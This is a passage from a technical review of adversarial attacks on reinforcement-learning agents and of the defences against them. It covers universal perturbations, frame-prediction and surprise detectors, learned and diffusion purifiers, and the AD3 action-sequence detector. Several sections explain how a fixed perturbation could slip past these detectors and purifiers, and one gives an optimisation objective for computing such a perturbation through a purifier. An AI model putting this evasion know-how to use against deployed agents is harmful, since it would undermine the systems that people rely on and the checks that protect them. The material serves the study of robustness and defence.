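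A high $\alpha$ also makes an alarm less likely, because the gap between the two margins is $3(1-\alpha)$, which is 2.4 when $\alpha = 0.2$ but only 0.3 when $\alpha = 0.9$. Tekgul and Marchal's version appears even more vulnerable. As they describe it, it takes the action chosen from the observed state and the one chosen from the predicted state, and compares the network's values for them in the predicted state. If the pattern leads to the same wrong action in both cases, the difference is zero and the detector raises no alarm.

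The size of $\alpha$ is hard to guess. Most of a Pong screen stays the same from frame to frame, so a predictor can do well by copying the background, and a constant pattern looks like background. But the predictor compresses the frames before drawing the next one, which may discard faint detail. Improving the predictor could help detection by reducing ordinary prediction errors, which Lin and colleagues found to be important, but it could also hurt detection by reproducing the attacker's pattern more faithfully.

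The older frames can cause harm even if the predicted frame is perfect. Tekgul and Marchal describe the policy's second input as a "partially predicted" state, which combines the predicted frame with older, stored ones. A fixed pattern remains on those stored frames. If all four frames contributed equally to the shift of -3, the three older ones would contribute -2.25, and the margin would be -0.25 even with $\alpha = 0$.

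The linear example may also explain why OSFW(U) did more damage than the UAP attacks. At the same bound, the OSFW(U) pattern is larger in total and may push the margin well below zero. The fainter UAP pattern may push it only slightly below zero, so removing even a little of the pattern could restore the right action. If the full pattern shifted the margin by -2.2 instead of -3, a predictor with $\alpha = 0.9$ would leave a margin of 0.02, and the policy would choose the right action.

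The complete recovery under FGSM is harder to explain. FGSM perturbs all four frames of the state, so a partly predicted state could still contain three perturbed frames, yet the agent kept its full score at every bound. Perhaps FGSM perturbations computed for different states partly cancel out. Or the defence may have worked from clean copies of the older frames, because an FGSM attacker overwrites the stored frames for each decision, whereas fixed patterns enter memory with the frames. In that case, part of the difference between the attacks would come from how they were delivered. Leaving each FGSM perturbation in the stored frames would distinguish between the two explanations.

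Tekgul and Marchal report returns, not alarm rates, so it is unclear whether the detector missed the fixed patterns or caught them and substituted wrong actions. The explanation based on $\alpha$ therefore remains untested. It would be easy to test by running the predictor on the same clean frames $x$ with and without the pattern on each frame, and measuring how much of the pattern appears in the output:

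$$\alpha = \frac{\left[G(x+r) - G(x)\right]\cdot r}{\|r\|_2^2}$$

If an attack begins partway through a game, the detector should work as intended on the first perturbed frame, because the prediction comes from clean frames. After each alarm, a defender could store the predicted frame instead of the observed one, which would keep the pattern out of later predictions. But the agent would then base new predictions on old ones, and small errors would build up. If the pattern were present from the first frame, there would be no clean frames to predict from.

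### Surprise in agents that model their world

Some newer agents do not need a separate frame predictor. DreamerV3 already has a model of its world, and it makes two estimates of its situation at each step. The prior, $p(z_t|h_t)$, depends only on its running summary of the past, $h_t$, while the posterior, $q(z_t|h_t,x_t)$, also uses the new observation $x_t$. The difference between them is called surprise:

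$$\text{surprise}_t = D_{KL}\left(q(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_t)\right)$$

$D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two estimates are identical and grows as they move apart.

In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) found that surprise rose with the strength of the noise they added in simulated driving and robot tasks. They used surprise to choose between sensors. If a camera fails, the agent looks for the combination of sensors that causes the least surprise and ignores the others. This protected the agent well, but in every experiment at least one sensor was unaffected.

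To give agents with only one sensor another way to recover, Zollicoffer and colleagues measured how well the model could reconstruct each frame. If the error was more than five standard deviations above its normal average, the agent rejected the frame and acted on the model's prediction instead, much as in Visual Foresight. In a simulated four-lane driving task, this agent scored higher than an unmodified one under glare, blocked views and three other kinds of corruption. Corrupting more frames generally did more harm than corrupting each frame more severely.

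Zollicoffer and colleagues note that predictions drift from reality, and their agent corrects this drift when it next accepts a frame. If a universal perturbation were in every frame, the agent would have to either reject them all and rely on drifting predictions indefinitely, or accept a frame that contains the perturbation.

One advantage of the single-sensor test over Visual Foresight is that it reconstructs each frame without using earlier ones, so a pattern in the agent's memory cannot make the current frame look normal. But the pattern may be too faint to detect. If the reconstruction stayed the same, a pattern bounded by 0.01 could raise the average pixel error by at most 0.01. Zollicoffer and colleagues tested ordinary corruption, not adversarial perturbations, so their results don't show whether that increase would trigger an alarm.

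Surprise does depend on memory, so a fixed pattern might reduce it just as it reduces the disagreement in Visual Foresight. Suppose the prior and posterior were both normal distributions with a variance of 1, and the pattern moved the posterior by 2. If the prior did not move, the surprise would be $2^2/2 = 2$. If the summary had absorbed enough of the pattern to move the prior by 1.8, the surprise would be only $0.2^2/2 = 0.02$. But the prior might not follow so closely. The model learned from clean frames, so if the perturbed frames suggested a scene that its learned dynamics could not produce, the surprise could recur at every step.

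Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, looked further ahead. Their method has DreamerV3 predict the next 16 steps, waits for those steps to happen and averages the error:

$$e_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} |\hat{x}_{t+i} - x_{t+i}|$$

An error above a threshold can trigger a response such as an emergency stop. The experimenters changed the physical situation but left the observations accurate. When they increased gravity by 50%, a simulated walking figure fell repeatedly, and the error rose with each fall. Tripling the gear ratio of a robot arm's elbow joint raised the error from about 0.4 to 1.0. Hitting a real quadcopter with a broomstick produced a clear peak in the error. Some other changes could not be told apart from noise in the average error, although individual measurements often still revealed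 them.

These results suggest an indirect way to detect a universal perturbation. Even if the predicted observations contained the pattern, an attack that made a robot fall could cause movements the model had not predicted. The alarm might come too late, since the harm would already have started. Domberg and Schildbach also compared predicted rewards with actual ones, and the difference rose clearly in the gravity and elbow experiments. An attacker who changes only observations cannot put the pattern into the actual rewards, but many agents receive no reward signal after deployment.

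Detectors based on learned dynamics can work well against standard attacks. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) tuned one to a 3% false positive rate in simple control tasks. It caught nearly all of the standard attacks but few of those designed to make the observations follow normal dynamics.

### Attacks on world-model agents

A universal perturbation is the same in every frame, so a detector cannot find it by looking for changes in the perturbation from one frame to the next. In *CIVA*, Wang and colleagues measured this change for several attacks on DreamerV3, averaged over all pixels and frames and apparently on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. It was exactly zero for the universal perturbation and between 4 and 34 for four attacks that compute each frame's perturbation separately. Their own attack, CIVA, smooths its perturbation over time, which kept the change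 between 0.3 and 0.7.

Smoothing barely weakened the attack. On the simulated walking task, CIVA lowered the return by 26.1% with smoothing and 26.8% without it. Smoothing also cut the frame-to-frame change from 1.75 to 0.65, so an attacker could adapt to each frame and still present a detector with a nearly constant pattern. Wang and colleagues did not test any detectors, so it is unknown how much this would help an attacker evade them.

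The universal perturbation was not consistently stronger than the per-frame attacks. On the walking task, it did far more damage than an older per-frame attack. Wang and colleagues attributed this to DreamerV3's running summary, which they said averages out changing perturbations. In Pong, however, the universal perturbation lowered the return only from 21 to 18, while the same per-frame attack lowered it to 7 and CIVA lowered it to 3. In Crafter, a survival game, the universal perturbation and CIVA both lowered the return from 10.1 to 7.1. The averaging explanation may hold for walking, but the Pong result shows that a running summary does not reliably protect an agent from changing perturbations.

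Weak attack settings can also make these agents look safer than they are. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) automated the choice of attack method, perturbation bound and number of optimisation steps. Its search starts with settings that worked on agents with similar internal behaviour, tries them on the new agent and uses the results to choose the next settings. Compared with an earlier style of automated search on DreamerV3, it increased the average normalised drop in return from 0.497 to 1.034 across 26 Atari games and from 0.319 to 0.682 across 20 control tasks.

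Some of that gain may come from larger perturbations, because the search could adjust the bound on their size as well as the attack method. Different methods were most often the best in Atari and in the control tasks. Guo and colleagues searched only attacks that compute a perturbation for each input, so a similar search over universal perturbations might find stronger ones than those in the CIVA comparison.

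An attack can do harm without being designed to maximise surprise. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested five attack objectives on four Dreamer-type agents and 20 control tasks in *ARB4WM*. One objective was to maximise the divergence between the posterior and the prior, which is the quantity a surprise detector measures. It was the most damaging in only 4 of the 80 combinations of agent and task. Lowering the agent's estimate of how good its situation was did the most damage in 32 combinations, and making its choice of action more random did so in 28. Zhang and colleagues did not report how much surprise these other attacks caused.

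Their timing experiments show how much the agents benefit from clean frames. The table gives the results for R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four agents, averaged over the five attacks and random noise on four tasks. A score of 1 means an agent keeps its full performance across a range of perturbation bounds.

| Frames perturbed | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.58 |
| First half of the episode | 0.75 |
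| Second half of the episode | 0.81 |
| Every second frame | 0.77 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.94 |

Perturbing the first half did more harm than perturbing the second. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors that stay in the agent's running summary after the attack stops. The agent recovered almost completely when there were three clean frames between perturbed ones. They did not test universal perturbations, but one that covers the whole episode would leave no clean frames for the agent to recover in.

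Zhang and colleagues also tried cleaning the frames before they reached the agent. JPEG compression and median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, recovered some of the lost performance, but much of that benefit disappeared when the attacker took the cleaning into account. Adding random noise helped less and sometimes lowered performance further. Cleaning helped a robot arm slide a plate but did little for an agent balancing a pole, perhaps because it blurred the thin pole.

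## Purifiers that try to remove the perturbation

JPEG compression and median filtering apply one fixed rule to every frame. Most purifiers for policies learn their rule from examples instead. Training starts with clean inputs and corrupted copies of them, and looks for a function $D$ that maps each copy back to its original:

$$\min_D \; \mathbb{E}\left[\|D(x+n) - x\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is a clean input and $n$ is the corruption. For a given input $y$, the best possible $D(y)$ is the average of all the clean inputs that could have produced $y$, weighted by how often each did so in training. A purifier can therefore use information about what corruption usually looks like and what clean inputs look like. A universal perturbation is mainly a problem for purifiers that depend on information about the corruption.

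### Why a constant offset can survive

Consider a purifier that averages each pixel over 16 frames of a still scene. A pixel's true value is 0.500. If each frame adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the average has an error of about $0.01/\sqrt{16} = 0.0025$, a quarter of the original. If each frame instead adds the same offset of 0.01, all 16 frames read 0.510, and so does their average. With both kinds of error,

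$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}(x + r + n_i) = x + r + \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} n_i$$

Averaging more frames would shrink the noise further but leave $r$ unchanged.

A learned purifier can do better if clean inputs rarely take the shifted value. Suppose a pixel's clean values and the training noise both follow normal distributions, with standard deviations $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_n$. The best $D$ then keeps a fraction $\sigma_x^2/(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_n^2)$ of any departure from the pixel's mean. With $\sigma_n = 0.01$, the purifier keeps 99% of an offset if the clean values vary widely ($\sigma_x = 0.1$), but only 1% if they hardly vary ($\sigma_x = 0.001$). The joint angle of a walking robot is like the first case, and the background of a Pong screen is like the second.

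The averaging argument applies to purifiers that distinguish noise only by its changes from frame to frame. It does not apply to a filter that blurs neighbouring pixels, because blurring a single frame would largely cancel a fixed pattern that alternates between +0.01 and -0.01 across the screen. It also does not apply to rounding, or to purifiers that have learned from universal perturbations or valid game screens.

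In *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments*, Ada, Martius and colleagues (2025) studied a natural version of the problem, in which an unknown offset $b$ shifts every observation in an episode, as a badly calibrated sensor might. The agent observes $o_t = s_t + b$, so infinitely many pairs of state and offset fit any single observation. An agent in a maze that reads its position as (3, 5) might be there, or at (2, 5) with an offset of one unit. They argue that standard methods of estimating a state from noisy readings cannot reliably identify such an offset.

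The agent can learn something about its true position by moving, because the offset cancels when it subtracts one observation from the next. If it moves three steps north and then hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of some wall, whatever position its sensors reported. Ada and colleagues' method generates positions that fit the recent movements and chooses among them using a forecast based on the offsets from earlier episodes. An attacker's perturbation need not follow any trend, so only the movement-based part would be likely to help against an attack.

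### Detect-and-denoise

Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, protected simulated robots with two added networks and left the policy unchanged. Both networks are recurrent variational autoencoders. They compress an observation, with some randomness in the compressed version, and then decode it, while keeping a memory of earlier observations. The defence works in three steps:

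1. The first network, the detector, reconstructs the newest observation $o_t$ as $o'_t$. It learned to do this from normal, unattacked movement.
2. It raises an alarm if any measurement differs from its reconstruction by more than a threshold, so that $\|o_t - o'_t\|_\infty > C$.
3. After an alarm, the second network, the denoiser, estimates the clean observation, and the policy acts on that estimate. Without an alarm, the policy acts on $o_t$.

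The experimenters generated training data for the denoiser by running two per-input attacks on recorded observations, so they did not need to make a robot fall. One attack pushes the policy's action as far as possible from its normal choice, and the other lowers the action's estimated value. They then tested the defence against these two attacks and two new ones. One new attack uses an adversary trained by reinforcement learning, and the other steers the robot towards bad actions chosen by a planner.

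The table gives average returns for three of the five robots. Each robot had one policy trained with PPO and one with TD3, another actor-critic method. Each arrow points from the return without the defence to the return with it.

| Robot and policy | Defended, no attack | Action-changing attack (used in training) | Learned adversary (new) | Defended, worst of four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | 3,506 | 390 → 2,219 | 267 → 2,814 | 2,219 |
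| Hopper, PPO | 3,201 | 271 → 2,615 | 247 → 3,068 | 2,615 |
| Ant, TD3 | 5,804 | 603 → 3,516 | -893 → 2,809 | 2,137 |
| Ant, PPO | 5,538 | -351 → 5,404 | 558 → 4,574 | 1,042 |
| Humanoid, TD3 | 5,438 | 431 → 4,849 | 585 → 5,130 | 4,042 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,429 | 531 → 3,161 | 415 → 3,630 | 1,695 |

The defence helped in every case, though recovery was uneven. The worst result for Ant with PPO came from the value-lowering attack, which was in the denoiser's training data. The detector missed less than 4% of attacked observations. On clean observations, its accuracy was at least 95%, and the defence reduced the return by at most 3% for these three robots.

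Xiong and colleagues did not test a universal perturbation, which could get past the defence in two places, the first being the detector. Like the frame predictor in Visual Foresight, a detector that remembers earlier observations may reproduce a pattern that was in them. If it reproduced 90% of a pattern on Ant, where the bound was 0.15, the remaining difference would be only 0.015, which might not reach the detection threshold. The detector may still notice a constant shift in a velocity reading, because the shift implies a drift in position that never appears. A constant shift in a position reading would not create this inconsistency, since every change in position would still be correct.

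The second weak point is the denoiser's training data. Suppose the training attacks always pushed a robot's measured lean towards zero, turning 0.50 into 0.35 and -0.50 into -0.35. The denoiser would learn to add 0.15 to positive readings and subtract 0.15 from negative ones. If a fixed attack then added 0.15 to every reading, the denoiser would restore -0.35 to its true value of -0.50. But it would also turn 0.65 into 0.80 when the true value was 0.50, doubling the error. The denoiser's success against two attacks it wasn't trained on is some evidence that it generalises, but both, like the training attacks, compute a new perturbation for each observation.

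The experimenters also tried adaptive attacks, which optimised the perturbation against the denoiser and policy together while trying to fool the detector. These reduced the defended return by at most a further 28%, for Ant with TD3, but the return rose by 63% for Hopper with TD3. An attacker who knows the defence can always reuse the original perturbation, so a rise means the adaptive search failed to find the best attack. The paper is also inconsistent about what the search optimised. In the main text, the attacker reduces the detector's reconstruction error, while in the appendix the attacker increases the distance between the reconstruction and the clean observation. The 28% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much damage a well-informed attacker could do.

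### Rounding, clustering and simpler denoisers

*On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) also found that attackers who knew about a denoiser did much more damage. It compared two ways of changing a policy's input. One trains an autoencoder to restore the clean state. The other simplifies both clean and attacked states so that they usually end up the same, and trains the policy on the simplified states from the beginning.

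They tried two kinds of simplification. Rounding moves each measurement to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values, much as feature squeezing reduces the number of grey levels in an image. Clustering replaces the whole list of measurements with the nearest of up to 500,000 typical states. The table gives returns on Ant, again with a bound of 0.15, under an attack that uses reinforcement learning to find harmful perturbations.

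| Defence | No attack | Attacker unaware of defence | Attacker aware of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,859 | -962 | -962 |
| Rounding | 6,543 | 899 | 719 |
| Clustering | 4,785 | 4,569 | 4,103 |
| Autoencoder | 6,002 | 1,384 | -154 |
| Variational autoencoder | 5,957 | 1,646 | -150 |

Both denoisers lost about two thirds of their benefit once the attacker could compute gradients through them. They had no separate detector or memory of earlier observations, so the result does not directly apply to detect-and-denoise, but it is another reason to doubt the mild losses in that study. Clustering was the most robust, but it reduced the return by 30% when there was no attack. It also doubled the training time, and Luu and colleagues considered it too computationally demanding for inputs as large as game screens.

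They did not test universal perturbations either, but the effect of rounding on a constant offset is easy to work out. On Walker2d, they rounded to steps of 0.1 and used a bound of 0.05. If the clean readings are spread evenly, adding 0.05 moves half of them to the next step, which changes their rounded values by 0.1, and leaves the other half unchanged. The average shift is still 0.05, so rounding does not remove the offset. A per-input attacker could change almost all of the rounded values by pushing each reading towards its nearest boundary. Rounding is therefore not especially weak against fixed patterns. It fails against both kinds of attack when the steps are too narrow, as on Ant, where they were only 0.05 wide.

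### A purifier trained on universal perturbations

A denoiser can learn from examples of universal perturbations. Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, built what they describe as the first dedicated defence of this kind, for image classifiers. They placed a small network, the perturbation rectifying network, in front of a classifier whose weights they kept fixed. They trained the new network to produce images that the classifier labelled the same way as the clean ones, without requiring it to restore the clean images themselves.

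Computing universal perturbations was slow, so they computed 20 and added synthetic ones to bring the set to 250. They made each synthetic perturbation by adding together random amounts of the real ones until the largest pixel change reached the bound, and kept it if its total length was similar to that of a real one. This works because the harmful directions are shared, so a mixture of effective perturbations tends to be effective too, though usually less so.

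A second component decides whether to use the rectified image. It subtracts the rectifying network's output from its input to isolate what the network removed, converts this difference into spatial frequencies, and passes them to a simple classifier trained to separate clean images from perturbed ones. If this simple classifier detects a perturbation, the main classifier labels the rectified image. Otherwise, the main classifier labels the original.

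The test images were new, and half were perturbed using five new patterns that pointed in very different directions from the training patterns. With perturbations bounded by 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, the detector was right 98.5% of the time for GoogLeNet, and the defended classifier kept 96.4% of its normal accuracy. These results are from 2017 and cover only classifiers that are now old and attackers who ignored the defence. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker with the rectifying network could compute stronger perturbations through it. They suggested keeping the network secret and argued that stronger perturbations would be easier to detect.

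The defence performed worse on perturbations that were less like those in training. When it was trained on patterns with a limit on total length and tested on patterns with a limit per pixel, the detector's accuracy for GoogLeNet fell from 98.5% to 81.3%, although the classifier kept 94.3% of its normal accuracy. Patterns computed for a different network were harder to defend against, and in the worst case the classifier kept 73.8% of its normal accuracy. Half of the test images were clean, so if the defence didn't harm those, accuracy on the perturbed half was slightly less than half of normal.

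The same design could protect a policy if the purifier were trained with the action the policy prefers in the clean state instead of the classifier's label. The defender could generate plenty of training examples, since Tekgul and Marchal's method computes a universal perturbation for an Atari agent in a minute or two. But choosing the correct action in most states would not guarantee a good return, and the attacker could compute a new perturbation against the policy and purifier combined.

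### Diffusion models and valid screens

A purifier based on a diffusion model needs no examples of attacks, because it learns only what clean frames look like. Training mixes a clean frame $x_0$ with random noise $\eta$ in increasing amounts:

$$x_i = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\,\eta$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_i$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the step number $i$ grows. A network learns to predict the noise at each step. A purifier treats the observed frame as partly noised, often after adding more noise, and runs the steps in reverse. Each reverse step removes some of the predicted noise, so the frame should become more like the training frames.

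A network trained to look for the pattern could still find it easily after the noise is added. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is ten times as large as a pattern of 0.01 at any one pixel. But across the 84 × 84 pixels of a frame, the pattern has a length of $0.01 \times 84 = 0.84$, while the noise along the pattern's direction is typically only 0.1. If the purifier removes the pattern, it does so because nothing like it appeared on the clean screens it learned from.

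Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, used this approach for Atari agents. They reasoned that pixel noise mostly produces "invalid" states, which cannot occur in play, and that a model of valid states should correct them. Their agent, DP-DQN, combines the purifier with pessimistic Q-learning, which chooses the action with the best worst-case value. The purifier does not need the perturbation's size as an input. Another diffusion defence, DMBP, also uses earlier observations to estimate the true state.

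A purifier that cleans each frame separately would treat a fixed pattern like any other, so repeating the pattern should not help the attacker. DMBP may be more exposed, because a universal perturbation would also be in the earlier observations it relies on. The same problem arises when an agent acts on a predicted frame. When Ada and colleagues applied DMBP to observations with a constant offset, they added a separate step to remove the offset.

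### SHIFT and the limits of faint perturbations

Diffusion purifiers withstand standard attacks well. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked DP-DQN in Freeway with several older methods and their own attack, SHIFT. PA-AD, one of the older methods, uses reinforcement learning to choose the direction of each perturbation. The last column gives the share of steps in which the agent's action differed from the one it would have chosen in the true state.

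| Attack | Return | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, bound 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% |
| PGD, bound 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% |
| PA-AD, bound 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% |
| Rotating every frame by one degree | 27.2 | 26.9% |
| Shifting every frame, apparently by one pixel | 26.8 | 22.1% |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% |

Perturbations bounded by 15/255 (about 0.06) had little effect here, although that bound is six times the size that ruined undefended agents in Tekgul and Marchal's experiments. Rotating or shifting every frame by the same amount did slightly more harm. These two attacks are the study's closest to a universal perturbation, but they do not add a fixed pattern. When a frame shifts by a pixel, the values that change depend on what the frame shows, so the changes move with the cars. They are also large at the edges of bright objects.

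SHIFT does more damage by producing frames that look like valid screens, which leaves the purifier little to remove. It uses its own diffusion model, trained to generate the next frame from recent play. At each generation step, the attack steers the frame towards one that will make the agent choose a low-value action, and a separate autoencoder keeps the result realistic. SHIFT-O generates frames from the true history and might, for example, erase a pedestrian from a driving scene. SHIFT-I generates them from the false history the agent has already seen, so the game the agent sees drifts away from the real one.

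In Pong, SHIFT-O lowered DP-DQN's return to -20.6 and DMBP's to -14.0, while SHIFT-I lowered both to about -21. SHIFT-I kept both returns below -20 even when it steered only a quarter of the frames, partly because it kept showing the agent imaginary frames in between. The attacker needs the true state at every step and has no limit on how much each pixel may change. SHIFT is therefore almost the opposite of a universal perturbation, and its success does not show that a faint, fixed pattern would also defeat these purifiers.

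Sun and colleagues think purifiers withstand the older attacks because bounded perturbations can hardly change what a frame depicts. Another possible explanation, suggested by recent work on image classifiers, is that the attacks were not adapted well enough to the purifier.

### What is left after purification

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026), Wang, Zheng and colleagues measured what purifiers do to small changes in photographs. They added random noise of 16/255 to each image several times, purified the results, and checked how each pixel responded. If a purifier restored the clean input, the noise would make no difference to its output, but this was true of relatively few pixels. Many others moved in the same direction whether the noise had raised or lowered them. The researchers concluded that purifiers usually weaken a perturbation by smoothing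 it and seldom restore the original.

This matters for a policy trained only on clean frames, because purified frames differ from both clean and attacked ones. One remedy is to train the policy on purified frames, as in the experiments with rounding and clustering. However, the measurement used random noise on photographs, and a simple game screen may be easier to restore.

They also showed that one attack could defeat many purifiers. Their attack computes gradients through a light, three-step diffusion purifier and averages them over five random runs. With a bound of 4/255, the resulting images fooled the classifier behind eight other purifiers 58% to 96% of the time, compared with 5% to 33% for plain PGD, which ignored the purifiers. An older method, which treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged, worked about 80% of the time against blurring filters. It worked only 16%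 of the time against one well-known diffusion purifier, because diffusion changes even clean images too much for that approximation to hold.

None of these studies tests a universal perturbation on a purifier that protects a policy. An attacker could make one by putting the purifier inside the usual search for a fixed pattern:

$$\max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{s,\omega}\left[J\left(\theta,\, g_\omega(s+r),\, y\right)\right]$$

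Here $g_\omega$ is the purifier, $\omega$ stands for its random choices, and $J$ is the same loss as in FGSM. The search already averages over many states, so also averaging over the purifier's randomness is no harder in principle. Wang and colleagues needed 2.3 minutes per image, which is far too long during play, but an attacker could compute a fixed pattern beforehand. At that rate, processing 500 recorded states would take about 19 hours.

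## Detecting an attack from the sequence of actions

Frame predictors and purifiers process the perturbed input, so a fixed pattern can interfere with the defence. Tekgul and Marchal proposed the Action Distribution Divergence Detector (AD3), which does not use the input. It records only the agent's actions and checks whether they follow one another in the usual way.

A trained agent's actions tend to form regular sequences. In Pong, an agent that has just moved its paddle up may be likely to move it up again, because the paddle often needs several steps to reach the ball. Tekgul and Marchal observed that the chance of each action following another stays about the same across episodes, and that attacks disrupt this regularity.

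### How AD3 works

AD3 summarises an agent's behaviour in a table of conditional probabilities, with a row for each last action $a$ and a column for each next action $b$:

$$P(b|a) = \frac{N(a,b)}{\sum_c N(a,c)}$$

$N(a,b)$ is the number of times that $b$ followed $a$. Pong has six actions, so its table has 36 entries. Tekgul and Marchal also tried sequences of other lengths, but pairs worked best. The detector has a training stage, a calibration stage and a monitoring stage:

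1. The agent plays $k_1$ clean episodes before deployment, and AD3 computes the learned table $P$ from all the actions in them.
2. The agent plays another $k_2$ clean episodes. After the first $t_1$ steps of each one, AD3 starts measuring how far the episode's own table diverges from the learned one. It sets the threshold at the $p$-th percentile of all these measurements.
3. During deployment, AD3 builds a new table $\hat{P}$ for each episode and updates it after every action. It again skips the first $t_1$ steps, then raises an alarm if the divergence stays above the threshold for a share $r$ of a window of $t_2$ steps.

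The paper's wording could also mean that the divergence must exceed the threshold by $r$ per cent, but the listed values of $r$, from 0.6 to 1.0, make more sense as a share of the window.

For Pong, Tekgul and Marchal used $k_1 = 12$, $k_2 = 24$, $p = 100$, $r = 0.9$, $t_1 = 400$ and $t_2 = 200$. The threshold was therefore the largest divergence in 24 clean games, and an alarm required the divergence to exceed this threshold in 180 of 200 steps. At 15 decisions a second, the earliest possible alarm comes almost 40 seconds into the game.

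The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For one row of the table, the divergence of the current episode from the learned behaviour is

$$D_{KL}\left(\hat{P}(\cdot|a)\,\|\,P(\cdot|a)\right) = \sum_b \hat{P}(b|a)\ln\frac{\hat{P}(b|a)}{P(b|a)}$$

Suppose that in clean play the agent follows "up" with "up" 80% of the time and with "down" 20% of the time. In a normal episode the shares might be 75% and 25%, and under attack they might be 50% and 50%. The divergences, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), are

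$$\text{normal: } 0.75\ln\tfrac{0.75}{0.8} + 0.25\ln\tfrac{0.25}{0.2} \approx 0.007$$

$$\text{attacked: } 0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.2} \approx 0.22$$

Tekgul and Marchal do not specify the direction of the divergence or how they combine the rows. In the opposite direction, from the learned table to the current one, the two values would be 0.007 and 0.19, so the choice of direction makes little difference in this example. It matters more when a table contains a zero. In the direction used here, the divergence becomes infinite if the current episode contains even one pair of actions that never occurred in the clean games. In the opposite direction, it stays infinite until the current episode has included every pair in the learned table. Either version needs a rule for unseen pairs, such as giving them a small probability.

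AD3 skips the first $t_1$ steps because a table based on few actions is unreliable. If a row has $m$ possible next actions and the agent has visited it $n$ times, chance alone produces an average divergence of about $(m-1)/(2n)$. With two possible actions, that is 0.05 after ten visits and 0.005 after a hundred. A divergence of 0.007 could therefore easily arise by chance even after a hundred visits, while 0.22 would be very unlikely to.

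### Why a fixed pattern has no special advantage

AD3's reference table comes from clean episodes that ended before the attack began, so the perturbation cannot affect the table, although it can affect a predicted frame. Unlike the theory behind SO-INRD, AD3 assumes nothing about how the attacker found the perturbation. If a fixed perturbation and a per-input one lead to the same actions, AD3 gives the same result for both.

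A fixed pattern could even be easier to detect, because it is present throughout the episode and its effects accumulate in the table. It may also push the agent towards one action repeatedly, as Korkmaz found in Crazy Climber, which would change the table more than a variety of mistakes would.

### Results in three games

Tekgul and Marchal tested AD3 on DQN, A2C and PPO agents in Pong, Freeway and Breakout. They used FGSM and the four attacks that reuse a pattern, all with a bound of 0.01. AD3 had perfect precision and recall for all 15 combinations of agent and attack in Pong, and for the A2C agent in Freeway. The table shows precision and then recall for four agents with weaker results.

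| Agent | FGSM | OSFW | UAP-S | UAP-O | OSFW(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, DQN | 1.0 / 0.8 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Freeway, PPO | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.6 |
| Breakout, DQN | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.2 / 0.2 |
| Breakout, A2C | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.8 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |

AD3's precision for the PPO agent in Breakout was 0.8 against OSFW, UAP-S and UAP-O. The missed attacks include both fixed and per-input perturbations, which supports the view that AD3's detection does not depend on which kind is used.

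The results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that AD3 "detects all known adversarial perturbations against DRL policies". AD3 caught only a fifth of the OSFW(U) attacks on the DQN agent in Breakout, and the experiments covered five attacks, none of which tries to make the agent take particular actions. In their slides on the work, Tekgul and Marchal acknowledge that AD3 is "not effective in Breakout" and has a high false positive rate for the DQN and PPO agents.

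The precision figures give a rough idea of how high that rate was. If each test used ten attacked games and ten clean ones, a precision of 0.7 with perfect recall means about four false alarms in ten clean games. The result of 0.2 for both measures would mean two correct alarms and eight false ones, so AD3 would have flagged clean games more often than attacked ones. But an agent's false positive rate should not depend on which attack is being tested, so a difference between four and eight false alarms would show how much results can vary in such small tests.

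### Few changed actions and short episodes

Tekgul and Marchal attribute the missed attacks to perturbations that changed too few actions. In Freeway, some attacks changed only 20% to 30% of the actions in an episode. Suppose an attack would change the row from 0.8/0.2 to 0.5/0.5 if it affected every step. If it affects only a quarter of the steps, the row becomes 0.725/0.275 and the divergence falls to 0.016, about a fourteenth of what it would otherwise be. Attacks therefore quickly become hard to distinguish from chance as they affect fewer steps.

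An attack can ruin an agent's performance without changing the sequence of actions enough for AD3 to detect it. AD3 missed a fifth of the FGSM attacks on the DQN agent in Freeway, and that agent lost its entire return under FGSM. Attacks that changed few actions seem to have done less harm to the PPO agent in Freeway, which kept a fairly high return under the attacks that AD3 often missed.

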